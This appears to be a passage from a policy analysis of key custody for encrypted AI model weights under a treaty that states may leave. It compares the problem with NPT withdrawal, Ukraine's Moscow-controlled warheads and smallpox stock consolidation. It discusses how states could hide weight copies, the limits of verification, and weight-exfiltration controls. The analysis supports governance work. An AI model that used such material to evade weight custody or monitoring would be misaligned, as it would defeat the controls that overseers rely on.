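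That second proposal assumes that a state's duty to admit inspectors survives its withdrawal, which is open to dispute. Letting inspectors in next year looks like future performance, from which Article 70 releases a state, and INFCIRC/153 supports that reading by tying the inspections to treaty membership. The group can reply that a state which bought reactors by promising inspections has already received its benefit under the bargain. The same dispute arises over custody of a key. Ten or so governments still thought it worth proposing an answer in 2024, more than twenty years after North Korea's exit, which suggests that Article 70 has not settled the question by itself.

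### The right of return

Some suppliers have gone further and reserved a right to take their goods back. Since 1978 the US Atomic Energy Act has required most nuclear cooperation agreements to oblige the recipient to keep safeguards on what it received for as long as it has control of it, even if the cooperation agreement ends. These agreements must also let the United States require the return of the material and equipment if the recipient explodes a nuclear device, or terminates or abrogates its IAEA safeguards agreement. The right of return extends to plutonium and other weapons-usable material that the recipient produced with American equipment or fuel. Since an INFCIRC/153 safeguards agreement ends when a state leaves the NPT, withdrawal should normally be enough to trigger this right.

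The 2008 agreement between the United States and India shows how much a determined buyer can soften a supplier's right to take back its goods. A party exercising this right must first consult the other, and it must pay the fair market value of what it removes and the costs of removal. The two governments also put on record that using the right would have profound implications for their relations.

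No supplier appears to have used a right of return against a state that refused to cooperate. India's 1974 nuclear test came close to raising the issue, because it used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but the reactor stayed in India and ran until 2010. The supply contracts dated from the 1950s and relied on a promise of peaceful use, so the episode is little evidence of whether a modern return clause would work. Many countries have sent research-reactor fuel back to the United States or Russia, but willingly and often with financial help.

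Iraq is the closest precedent for a forced return of nuclear fuel. Between 1991 and 1994, the IAEA removed the highly enriched uranium that France and the Soviet Union had supplied and flew it to Russia. It did so under a binding Security Council resolution after Iraq had lost a war, and the suppliers' contracts had little to do with it. A supplier without similar backing has to ask the withdrawing state to ship the fuel back. If a custodian held an AI model's key, the withdrawing state would instead need the custodian's cooperation to use the model.

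In September 2009 the Security Council tried to make such terms normal through Resolution 1887. The Council promised to take up any notice of withdrawal from the NPT without delay, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It encouraged exporters to demand the right to take back supplied goods if the recipient ended its safeguards agreement or the IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance. It also urged them to require that safeguards on supplied goods continue after the agreement ended, but it did not make either condition mandatory. In 2024 the Vienna Group was still asking for suppliers to adopt standard clauses on dismantling and return.

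### The 2026 Review Conference

The NPT's members had a chance to endorse part of this in New York between 27 April and 22 May 2026, at the conference they hold about every five years to review the treaty. The first draft of the outcome document had two paragraphs on withdrawal, which covered, among other things, a state's responsibility for violations it committed before leaving. Canada asked to keep them, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). Cameroon supported them as a reminder that earlier obligations remain in effect. Japan accepted that Article X gives a right to leave, but insisted that a notice of withdrawal cannot excuse a state that has acquired nuclear capabilities illegally.

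The conference then failed to agree on other subjects. A day before the end, its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a revision. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) counts 45 operative paragraphs in it, down from 93 in the previous version. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last draft covered disarmament, non-proliferation, the Middle East, peaceful uses and the review process. Withdrawal had no section of its own, and the president had also removed the reference to North Korea.

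Viet never put that draft to a decision. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) traces the final breakdown mainly to a dispute between the United States and Iran over one paragraph on Iran's nuclear programme. The conference, the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, therefore adopted nothing on withdrawal, and the next one is in 2031. The withdrawal paragraphs do not seem to have caused the failure, but they were lost with the rest of the draft. This is a reason to put exit terms into a treaty at the start, because adding them later by consensus gives a veto to every member, including one that is thinking of leaving.

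### Survival clauses outside the nuclear field

Some treaties include a survival clause, which settles in advance that certain obligations stay in force after a party leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, has one of the longest. Under Article 47, investments that exist on the day a state's withdrawal takes effect keep the treaty's protection for another 20 years. Italy left on 1 January 2016. The following year the British oil company Rockhopper brought a claim over Italy's refusal to let it develop an offshore field, and in 2022 arbitrators awarded it about €190 million. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 on grounds concerning one of the arbitrators, after Italy had spent eight years defending the case.

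The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, has a survival clause with no time limit. Withdrawal takes effect after a year and does not stop the court from continuing with any matter it was already considering. The Philippines gave notice in March 2018, a month after the court's prosecutor had opened a preliminary examination of killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs. In 2021, two and a half years after the withdrawal took effect, judges authorised a full investigation of crimes from the period of membership. Philippine police arrested the former president in March 2025, and the government sent him to The Hague. That October, the court's pre-trial judges rejected the defence's argument that the withdrawal had ended the court's jurisdiction.

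The Rome Statute's withdrawal clause allowed the case against Duterte to continue after the Philippines left, but the International Criminal Court has no police force, and he reached The Hague because a later Philippine government was willing to arrest him. Under the Energy Charter Treaty, an investor with an award can pursue a state's assets in other countries. A custodian with a surviving right to hold a key would need neither a cooperative government nor a private claimant, because it could exercise that right simply by not releasing the key.

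The 20-year period suggests a compromise between returning a key and destroying it. A treaty could let the custodian hold the key for a fixed time after withdrawal and then require its return. AI models age quickly, so a model recovered after three or four years would probably be well behind the best ones. The state would keep its property, and the other members would get most of the delay that destruction offers. The compromise works less well if the danger lies in what the model can do in absolute terms, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen remains dangerous even when better models exist.

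### Who owns what the key unlocks

In the nuclear trade, a right of return makes intuitive sense because the uranium belonged to the supplier or at least came from it. A deposited key, however, unlocks a model that the state or one of its companies trained with its own money and data. Even if the custodian generated the key, withholding it deprives the owner of the whole investment. If ownership decided the question, the custodian would return the key. The agreement with India requires a supplier to pay even for taking back its own goods, so a state that lost a model it had built itself would have an obvious case for compensation.

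American nuclear law weakens this argument somewhat, because the right of return also covers what a recipient makes with supplied equipment. If a country puts its own uranium into an American reactor, the United States may claim the resulting plutonium. A government that exported AI chips could similarly require, as a condition of sale, that the key to any large model trained on them go to the custodian and stay there if the buyer left the treaty. Few countries can make frontier chips, so this condition might cover many potential members. It would not cover a state that trained models on chips it made itself, and the states whose departure would matter most are the most likely to make their own.

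Ownership also need not settle the matter, because a state can agree in advance to lose something it owns, provided the treaty makes that clear. Governments own their missiles, for example, and still sign treaties that require them to destroy some.

### What a key clause would have to settle

The clause should start with ownership, because the law that applies by default depends on who owns the key. It would have to state whether depositing a key lends it to the custodian or gives it up permanently, whether a private developer has any claim to it, and whether anyone owes compensation if it is never returned. If the custodian has a separate agreement with each state, that agreement needs the same terms and must not expire when the state withdraws.

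The rule also needs a trigger, most obviously notice of withdrawal. The American right of return instead depends on conduct, such as exploding a device or ending inspections, so it can apply to a state that never announces it is leaving. A key clause could likewise freeze all access when a state expels inspectors or gives notice. Any irreversible step could wait until the withdrawal takes effect, which would respect the state's right under Article 68 to revoke its notice.

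The default rule should tell the custodian what to do with the key when nobody gives it a valid instruction. This may matter more than the rule for the normal case, because members are likely to be divided when a major power leaves. Holding the key is the only default that allows it to be returned or destroyed later. But if the hold has no time limit, a deadlock among members makes it a permanent confiscation, which gives states the same motive to hide a copy as a rule requiring destruction.

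The clause would also have to cover disputed withdrawals like North Korea's, which Finke excludes from his proposal. The Vienna Convention's procedure takes too long and ends without a binding decision, so the clause would need to name a court or panel, give it a deadline of weeks, and order the custodian to hold the key until it rules. Under Article 60, an unlawful repudiation is a material breach. A ruling against the leaving state could therefore give the other members grounds to suspend any duty to return the key, and the clause could let them do so without unanimity.

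The hardest case to draft for is the collapse of the whole treaty. Under Article 55, a treaty does not end just because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force, so a custodian could find itself holding a dozen states' keys on behalf of three remaining members, with no budget. If every member left, nobody would have authority over the custodian. Under threshold sharing, the shares would be held by governments that no longer had any treaty obligations to one another. The clause for this case could require either the return of every key on the same day, so that no state got a head start, or the destruction of them all. Simultaneous return would restore every member's models when trust among them was lowest. Destruction would most harm the states that had deposited their best models and least harm any that had cheated, and an honest government would have to weigh that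 before depositing anything.

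## Ukraine's inherited warheads, which Moscow controlled

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, newly independent Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, but Moscow kept the authority to launch it. This is the closest parallel to a state that has an encrypted AI model in its own data centre while someone else holds the key.

Pifer (2011), an American diplomat who helped negotiate the weapons' removal, gives the fullest count in *The Trilateral Process*. Ukraine had 1,272 warheads for its 176 intercontinental missiles and 672 nuclear-armed cruise missiles for its 44 bombers. That made 1,944 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Ukraine also had about 2,500 tactical warheads, which are meant for shorter ranges. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, gives slightly lower strategic figures and notes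 that estimates of the cruise missiles alone range from 588 to more than 1,000.

### Possession, administration and launch

The Soviet military had built its strategic forces as a single system, with underground cables running from the missile fields to Moscow. On 25 December 1991 the last Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, resigned and handed the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike to Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia (Budjeryn and Sinovets, *Denuclearization Again?*, 2018). Five days later the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association of former Soviet republics, decided that Yeltsin could use the weapons only with the agreement of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

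Ukraine therefore had a formal veto, but it also wanted a technical means of blocking a launch. In April 1992 the director of a Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems told the government that adding a "blocking button" would require Russia's consent. That month President Leonid Kravchuk ordered his defence ministry to take "administrative control" of the strategic forces. This covered staffing, guarding, day-to-day maintenance and almost everything else except the power to launch. The troops began to swear loyalty to Ukraine.

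Even physical possession depended on whom the soldiers obeyed. Russia was collecting the tactical warheads, and Kravchuk had halted the transfers for several weeks because he had no proof that Russia was destroying them. In early May 1992, he told reporters in Washington that about half had left Ukraine. The next day he said that all of them had, except those of the disputed Black Sea Fleet. Pifer thinks that either Kravchuk's own ministry had not kept him informed or the Russians had removed the weapons without telling Ukrainian officials. According to RFE/RL, some military chains of command still led to Moscow, and officers who heard that their leadership had approved a shipment simply sent it.

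By autumn 1993, only Ukrainians were guarding the strategic warheads in storage. Until they learned this, American officials had assumed that Russian troops guarded the warheads and Ukrainians formed an outer ring. The Russian military was fairly calm about the arrangement, because its officers had served alongside the Ukrainian officers and trusted them. It had also removed the firing devices from the stored warheads.

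Accounts differ on who could launch the missiles. Both governments said that a launch needed orders from Russian headquarters and the Ukrainian president, and Kravchuk once showed a visitor an envelope that he said contained the codes. But according to an official American history quoted by the Cato Institute, the preplanned launch codes were in the rocket army's underground command centres, and nobody denied that launch authority remained in Moscow. Ukraine never got the button that would have let it block a launch, so its veto was probably a political promise that Russia could have broken.

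| | Ukraine's strategic warheads, 1993 | An encrypted model under a hold rule |
|---|---|---|
| Physical possession | Ukraine | The leaving state |
| Administrative control | Ukraine, with Russian help to service the warheads | The leaving state |
| Ability to use it | Russia, perhaps with Ukraine's consent | Neither side alone |

### How long Ukraine would have needed

The best-known short estimate comes from Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command at the Brookings Institution. In *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (1993), he thought that Ukraine might establish a credible missile deterrent against Moscow within several months. He thought that if Ukraine seized the missiles intact, it might quickly bypass the Russian locking devices, and the only major hurdle left would be retargeting them. He was less sure who controlled the bombers' weapons. Ukraine might already have had custody of them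 in practice, although Russian locks were probably still in place and Russia had reportedly removed guidance parts from the cruise missiles.

Blair's estimate assumed that Russia would not interfere while Ukraine did the work, but he warned that Russia might use force. He gave no technical detail to support the figure, so it is best read as an informed judgement. American officials at the time also believed that Ukraine might be able to gain independent launch control, though they thought Russian warnings about it were overstated.

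The people who would have had to run a Ukrainian deterrent were more pessimistic. Soon after independence, senior officers of the rocket army in Ukraine spent a day with foreign and defence ministry officials, working out what it would take to keep the weapons. Ukraine would need its own control system and a supply of tritium, a gas that boosts a nuclear explosion and decays over time. It would also need a way to dispose of old warheads, and a way to be confident in the remaining ones without a test site or Soviet test data. The warheads lasted 10 to 15 years at most, and many would expire by the end of the 1990s. Keeping the weapons would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. Pifer suggests that the government kept this review quiet because publishing it would have weakened its bargaining position.

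Volodymyr Tolubko, a retired missile commander in parliament, was one of the few who argued openly for a lasting deterrent. Even he wrote in July 1993 that Ukraine could keep one only in close cooperation with Russia. The foreign ministry answered that Russia would agree to this only in return for a political and military union, which most Ukrainian leaders were trying to escape. Volodymyr Horbulin, who became national security adviser in 1994, later said that Ukraine had lacked the money and the time to make the arsenal independent.

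Blair and the Ukrainian officers could both have been right, because they were estimating different things. Getting some missiles ready to fire might have taken months, while maintaining a reliable force would have taken years and required a new industry. The shorter estimate is more relevant to AI, because a state that decrypted its model once could keep the decrypted copy and run it indefinitely.

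Ukraine could also have tried to get around the locks by taking the warheads apart and reusing their uranium and plutonium in new bombs. Some experts at the April 1992 meeting wanted to dismantle the warheads in Ukraine, but their aim was to turn the material into reactor fuel. There are few estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed to build new bombs from the material. Budjeryn notes that the country had research reactors, uranium mines and a missile factory but lacked key elements of a full weapons programme. A more recent estimate, which the Kyiv Independent attributes to speculation in The Times of London, is a few months for a basic bomb. That estimate is for a bomb made from spent power-station fuel, so it is a poor guide to what Ukraine could have done with the inherited warheads.

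Ukraine never seriously tried to take control of the weapons. The locks were unbroken when the last warheads left, but without such an attempt, this is weak evidence that the locks would have withstood a determined one.

### Owning weapons it could not fire

Ukraine mainly claimed that it owned the weapons. In December 1992 its foreign ministry told Western embassies that, as one of the Soviet Union's heirs, the country had a right to all the components of the warheads on its soil. The ministry added that Ukraine had not sought control of the explosive devices, because Article II of the NPT forbids states without nuclear weapons to acquire such control. On this view, a state could own a weapon without possessing it in the sense the treaty prohibited.

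Russia rejected the distinction. Its diplomats argued that a state which owned nuclear weapons could not join the NPT as a state without them, and the treaty had no category for temporary owners. The United States mostly avoided the question of who owned the weapons, but it accepted that Ukraine was entitled to the value of the highly enriched uranium inside them, which power stations could use once it was diluted.

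Ukrainians also disagreed about what ownership was for. Kravchuk mainly wanted recognition and fair payment for giving the weapons up. Yuri Kostenko, the environment minister, wanted to keep some of them until Ukraine had found another way to protect itself. In November 1993 Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, ratified START I, the 1991 treaty on cutting American and Soviet long-range weapons, but attached conditions. It claimed that Ukraine owned the weapons, demanded compensation and security guarantees, and agreed to eliminate only 42 per cent of the warheads.

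Ukraine had leverage to press these demands even though it could not launch the weapons. START I could not take effect until Ukraine joined the NPT, because Russia had made that a condition. Nobody could remove the missiles without Ukraine's cooperation unless they invaded. The uranium also had a market value that the negotiators could divide.

### The Trilateral Statement

As a compromise, Blair had proposed removing all the warheads from their missiles and storing them in depots inside Ukraine, where American, Russian and Ukrainian inspectors would watch them continuously. Similar teams would watch stored warheads in the United States and Russia. This would have slowed any attempt to take control and made it visible, though the warheads would have stayed within Ukraine's reach, as the fuel rods stayed within North Korea's. Russia and Ukraine instead negotiated over sending the warheads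 to Russia. In September 1993 they announced a deal that collapsed almost immediately, partly because they disagreed over whether it covered "all" the warheads.

The United States then joined the talks, and on 14 January 1994 Kravchuk, Yeltsin and US President Bill Clinton signed the Trilateral Statement. Ukraine agreed to send every warhead to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia would compensate Ukraine for the uranium in the warheads by supplying fuel for its power stations, and the United States would give at least $175 million towards dismantling weapons and storing nuclear material safely.

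Within ten months, Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads while Russia delivered fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the exchange. Ukrainian experts would watch the warheads being dismantled, which gave Ukraine some assurance that Russia was not adding them to its own arsenal.

The presidents put two promises in private letters because they were too sensitive to publish. Ukraine would complete the transfer by 1 June 1996, and Russia would compensate it for the tactical warheads already transferred. Officials later agreed to write off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukraine's energy debt.

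### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine also wanted protection, and the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom gave it security assurances in the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994. The three states promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force against it except in self-defence or as the UN Charter otherwise allowed. They also promised not to coerce it economically, and not to use nuclear weapons against it unless Ukraine and a nuclear-armed state together attacked them or their allies. If someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, they would seek help for it from the UN Security Council. The signatories would consult if questions arose about these commitments.

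The three governments had already made most of these promises elsewhere. American officials chose the word "assurances" because "guarantees" suggested the kind of binding commitment the United States gives its NATO allies. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both, so the Americans had read their interpretation into the record during the January talks. Budjeryn writes that Ukrainian leaders knew how weak the commitments were.

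In November 1994 Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, passed a law on joining the NPT that still called Ukraine the owner of the nuclear weapons it had inherited. It also said that if a nuclear state used or threatened force against Ukraine's territory, or coerced it economically, Ukraine would regard this as jeopardising its supreme interests. That wording came from Article X, the treaty's withdrawal clause, so Ukraine was stating in advance a reason for which it might withdraw.

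The last two trains of warheads left on 31 May 1996, a day before the secret deadline. By then Ukraine had held weapons it could not launch for nearly four and a half years. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine called for consultations under the memorandum but did not leave the NPT. Leaving would not have brought the warheads back, because the settlement did not provide for their return. A state whose key a custodian has destroyed is in much the same position, because it can withdraw from the treaty but cannot recover its model by doing so.

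### Whether giving them up was a mistake

Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 revived the argument that Ukraine should have kept its weapons. The Washington Times (2023) reported that some observers now considered giving them up a mistake, although Ukraine never had independent command of the arsenal. The Kyiv Independent describes Ukrainians as feeling betrayed both by Russia, which invaded, and by Western governments, which did not honour their assurances. It cites a poll in which most Ukrainians supported regaining nuclear status.

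By contrast, Budjeryn argues in her book *Inheriting the Bomb* that giving up the weapons was right for Ukraine as well as for the world, according to Current (2023). The Cato Institute maintains that the arsenal could not have deterred anyone because Ukraine could not use it. That goes a little too far, since Blair thought Ukraine might have gained the ability to use it within months, and Russia could not have been certain that Ukraine would fail. The Lugar Center's *The Role of Nuclear Weapons During the Crisis in Ukraine* argues that keeping the weapons would have led to far worse events long before 2014.

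The disagreement depends largely on the period between Ukraine's first attempt to seize control of the warheads and the point when it had a working force. Ukraine would have been most vulnerable then, because it would have provoked Russia without yet being able to deter it. It also had hyperinflation, owed Russia large sums for gas and needed Western loans. Critics of the decision to give up the warheads have to explain how Ukraine would have survived those months and then replaced warheads that were about to expire. Their stronger argument is that Ukraine received too little protection in return, though the United States had refused to offer more.

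A state trying to recover an AI model might face less danger than Ukraine would have. Russia would probably have noticed an attempt to take over missile bases, but engineers could attack a locked chip in an ordinary laboratory, and the other members might not find out until the model was running.

### Warheads and encrypted weights

The Russian codes blocked the use of weapons that were otherwise nearly complete, which is why Blair could imagine Ukraine getting round them. An encrypted model cannot run without its key, which favours the custodian as long as the key is abroad. If the key were sealed in a chip in the state's own data centre, the state would be in something like Ukraine's position, since it would physically hold everything needed to run the model.

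Maintenance would be less of a problem for a state leaving an AI treaty than it was for Ukraine. According to Russia in Global Affairs, emergency work on the warheads had to take place at the manufacturer's site, and Ukraine's takeover of the bases disrupted the central servicing system. Ukraine had some leverage, because a Ukrainian factory serviced missiles based in Russia, but its arsenal was still losing value every year. An encrypted model file needs no servicing and does not decay, so a government could keep it for decades in the hope of obtaining the key.

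The ability to copy a model also helps the leaving state. Officials could count Ukraine's warheads as they were loaded onto trains, and after the last train Ukraine had none. Removing an encrypted model from a country would achieve little, since the state could have stored duplicates anywhere. The duplicates are harmless while the key is safe, but a leaked key would make all of them usable. The custodian therefore can't rely on removal, as was done in Ukraine, and has to control or destroy the key.

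The uranium in the warheads was valuable even without the codes. Ukraine could sell it or, at least in theory, use it to make another weapon. A state cannot reuse anything in an encrypted file without the key, so the custodian has a stronger position and the state has less to bargain with. But the state would still have its chips and could use them to train another model.

Ukraine also had a reason to give up its warheads that a state with a locked AI model would lack. While the warheads remained, Russia might have been able to launch nuclear weapons from Ukrainian soil, and Ukrainian leaders feared that the shared command would keep their country under Moscow's influence. A custodian that has only the key cannot run the model, so a state may be willing to leave its model locked for much longer than Ukraine was willing to keep the warheads.

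The step-by-step exchange of 1994 would be hard to repeat with a key. If Russia had stopped sending fuel, Ukraine could have kept the remaining warheads. A custodian that returns a key gives up all its leverage over that model at once, so it could return keys in stages only if the state had several models under separate keys. Ukrainian experts could also watch Russia dismantle a warhead, but the state would have no comparable way to verify that a key had been destroyed.

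## Secret copies, from smallpox virus to model weights

Nobody can count the copies of a model the way officials counted Ukraine's warheads. If a state has kept even one unencrypted copy, it can use the model without the custodian's key. The smallpox virus raises a similar difficulty because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample. From the 1970s, the World Health Organization (WHO) tried to get every country to destroy its samples or hand them over.

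### From 75 laboratories to two

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. By then WHO was already looking for laboratory stocks of the virus. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter of WHO's history of the eradication campaign, describes how WHO staff wrote to governments and 823 laboratories in 1975. They also searched the medical literature for laboratories that had published work on the virus. Of 181 countries, 176 replied, and 74 laboratories reported stocks. China did not reply, but an institute in Beijing also had the virus.

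Many laboratories had kept the virus only to compare it with suspicious samples, and by July 1977, 57 of the 74 had agreed to destroy or transfer it. In 1978 an accident at a laboratory in Birmingham, England, infected two people and killed one, which made several of the remaining European directors more eager to give up their stocks. In 1980 WHO's member states urged all holders to destroy the virus or send it to one of four approved centres. Britain sent its collection to the United States in 1982 and South Africa destroyed its stock the next year, according to Chatham House's *Smallpox* (2011). That left two repositories, in Atlanta and Moscow.

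WHO had neither the authority nor the means to check any of this. *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* (Tucker, 2009) describes the consolidation as resting on good faith. Ownership was also poorly documented. When WHO asked in 2007 who owned the transferred stocks, seven states replied. One said it still owned the stocks it had handed over, and the other six had either waived their rights or never addressed them. If an AI treaty left the ownership of keys this vague, the custodian might not learn of a depositor's claim until the depositor was withdrawing from the treaty.

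### Stocks that nobody declared

Virologists at some laboratories mistakenly told WHO that they had no smallpox virus and later found some. In 1979, forgotten stocks turned up in California and Tanzania.

The best-known find came in 2014, when staff at the US National Institutes of Health found 16 vials in a cold room. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), six of them contained live virus, including a previously unrecorded strain. The vials had been in storage for more than 60 years. The United States ran one of the two official repositories and had no obvious reason to hide a few samples elsewhere, so it had probably lost track of them. WHO staff and other witnesses watched the vials being destroyed, but this did not show whether there were more.

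The Soviet Union, which hosted the other repository, seems to have deceived WHO. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior official in its biological weapons programme, defected in 1992 and told the CIA that the Soviet Union had produced several tons of smallpox virus for use as a weapon. He also said that a Siberian laboratory called Vector had worked on the weapon. Two years later Russia moved its repository from Moscow to Vector without asking WHO first. A treaty that gave shares of a key to several governments would likewise have to allow for the possibility that one of them was cheating.

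Other suspicions have been harder to settle. Tucker reports that the CIA had circumstantial evidence of undeclared stocks, possibly in Iran, Iraq and North Korea. *The Role of Brincidofovir in Preparation for a Potential Smallpox Outbreak* cites an American intelligence review which concluded that four countries, including Iraq and North Korea, had undeclared stocks. After the 2003 invasion, American-led teams searched Iraq and found no direct evidence that it had kept the virus. Even that search could not strictly prove that no vial existed, and few verification systems will ever have as much access to a country as an occupying army.

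### Postponing destruction

WHO's advisers meant the two repositories to be temporary. In 1986 they recommended destroying the remaining virus in October 1987, and in 1990 they proposed the end of 1993. The Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) records that in 1994 the advisers voted unanimously for destruction, and that most preferred June 1996. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, then chose June 1999. Shortly before that date, it approved a research programme instead.

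Suspected secret stocks were a large part of the reason the known stocks of smallpox virus were not destroyed. Governments and scientists who wanted to keep the virus argued that two guarded stocks were less dangerous than unknown ones, and that research with live virus would produce better treatments. The first drug approved for smallpox followed in 2018. Supporters of destruction worried about accidents and theft by insiders. They also thought a complete ban would make it easier to treat any later possession as a crime. According to WHO's *根除天花* (2024), a report to its Executive Board, WHO's advisers still considered access to live virus essential in October 2023.

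The same argument could arise over a key. If the other members suspected that a departed state had a hidden copy of its model, some might want the custodian to preserve the key so that they could study the model and prepare defences, though they would also need a copy of the encrypted file. A rule requiring the custodian to destroy the key would prevent this study without affecting the hidden copy.

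Even the destruction of declared samples can be hard to confirm. In 2008 Vector announced that it had thrown out 200 samples that no longer grew, which reduced its collection from 891 to 691. WHO had not verified this, and Tucker complained that the announcement removed much of the Russian collection from the official inventory.

### Making the virus again

In January 2018 researchers at the University of Alberta published an account of how they had used manufactured DNA to recreate horsepox, a relative of smallpox that many considered extinct. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018), it was the first time anyone had made a virus of this family from scratch. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* reports that the work cost about $100,000 and took about six months.

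Guarding the official smallpox stocks gives less protection if a laboratory can make the virus without them. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* concludes that destroying those stocks is pointless because the virus could be synthesized or recovered from forgotten vials. That seems too strong, because destruction would still remove the risk of an accident or theft at the repositories. WHO forbids other laboratories from holding more than 20 per cent of the virus's genetic material, but it cannot enforce the limit.

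*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes how the US government and DNA manufacturers considered ways to strengthen the screening of orders after the horsepox result. Screening orders shifts control from the stored virus to the supplies needed to make it. Proposals to track AI chips are similar, because a state that has lost its model can use chips to train another.

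Smallpox has not returned since 1978, so consolidating the virus stocks has probably worked well against accidents. That record is much weaker evidence that custody can stop a government from keeping a secret stock.

### Two terabytes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*. At two bytes each, these would take up 5.6 terabytes, which could still fit on a single large drive.

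A plaintext copy of the weights may well predate the custody arrangement. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that training leaves many copies behind and that someone could have taken one before monitoring started. It describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem and suggests that a state might be unable to prove it had deleted every copy even if it had. A government that did everything the treaty required would therefore remain under suspicion.

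A search that finds nothing may not reassure the other members much. Suppose they think there is an even chance that a state has a hidden copy, and that their inspectors would find one such copy in ten. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that a copy exists is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47.

If the probability that a hidden copy exists was 50 per cent before an inspection, finding nothing lowers it only to 47 per cent, because the inspectors would have missed most hidden copies. If they could find nine copies in ten, the probability would drop to about 9 per cent.

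The file is also useless without enough chips. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on groups of at least 64 AI processors, so a government that has the file but no data centre gains very little. *The Closing Window* therefore recommends that, when a developer creates a catastrophically dangerous model, monitors should at least check what the developer's chips run. This could catch a member state using a hidden copy, but the monitoring would end once the state withdrew and sent the monitors home, unless some of the treaty's obligations survived withdrawal and the state honoured them.

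### When a hidden copy is worth keeping

For a government joining the treaty, a hidden copy is a kind of insurance. The government gains from keeping one when

qV > dS,

where q is the chance that it will leave the treaty or be locked out of its model, V is what the copy would be worth to it then, d is the chance that the other members detect the copy, and S is the penalty if they do. Storage costs so little that the formula ignores it.

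Some invented numbers show how the exit rule affects the choice. Let q = 0.2, d = 0.1 and S = 15. Under a destroy rule, a state that leaves has no other way to use its old model, so let V = 10. The expected gain from keeping a copy is 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the expected penalty is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, so the state keeps one. Under a return rule, the state would get its key back, so a copy would only save it a short wait and protect it if the custodian broke its promise. Let V = 1 in this case. The expected gain is then 0.2, well below 1.5, so the state does not keep a copy. Even if it were certain to leave, the expected gain would be only 1, and it still would not keep one.

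The rules that best deny a leaving state its model therefore also reward hiding a copy most.

Suppose ten states join and these numbers apply to each. Under a return rule, none hides a copy, and about two leave and get their models back openly. Under a destroy rule, all ten hide copies and the other members catch about one. The states that leave will probably still have their models. About seven other undetected copies will remain in states that never left, where thieves could steal them and the custodian could not control them. With these numbers, destruction does almost nothing to stop leaving states from keeping their models, and it makes the treaty less safe for everyone else.

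Real states would differ in how likely they thought they were to leave. A state that saw only a 10 per cent chance of leaving would expect to gain 1 from a secret copy, less than the expected penalty of 1.5, so it would not hide one. If it later left, the destroy rule would work as intended. Destruction is therefore more effective against governments that joined in good faith and changed their minds than against those that planned to leave from the start.

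A destroy rule might lower q by making a state less likely to leave voluntarily, since it would lose its model. In the example, the state stops gaining from a hidden copy once q falls below 0.15. But q also includes the chance that other members lock the state out, which the rule would not reduce. A state that already has a hidden copy also has less to fear from the rule.

### Hedging against a lockout

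In June 2026, governments were reminded that they can lose access to AI. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that states without their own frontier developers should store the weights of a fallback model at home, along with enough chips to run it. They compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

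Their advice concerns weights that a state has obtained lawfully, so it is not an argument for cheating on a treaty. The episode was also a single case that lasted a few weeks and involved foreign companies' services. Still, it suggests that even friendly governments will put q above zero when someone else can cut them off. Key custody is designed to give outsiders that power over a model the state may have built itself.

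The same advice suggests a way to reduce V. If a treaty let each state keep a weaker model outside custody, a hidden copy of the stronger model would be worth only the difference between the two. In the invented example, if the weaker model lowered V from 10 to 7, the expected gain would fall to 1.4, just below the expected penalty.

The members would have to agree on how strong the fallback model could be. British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, which suggests a real gap. But it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and some members might consider such a model too dangerous to leave outside custody.

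### Making a hidden copy less attractive

Custody could begin with the first step of training, so that no plaintext copy ever left the custodian's control. Model locking has this aim, and the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues suggests what else would be needed. It would confine the weights to enclaves, each in a single building and on a network with no outside connection. Only approved code could run there, and two people would have to authorise critical operations. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow any theft. At a hypothetical limit of one megabit per second, 2 terabytes would take about six months to get out.

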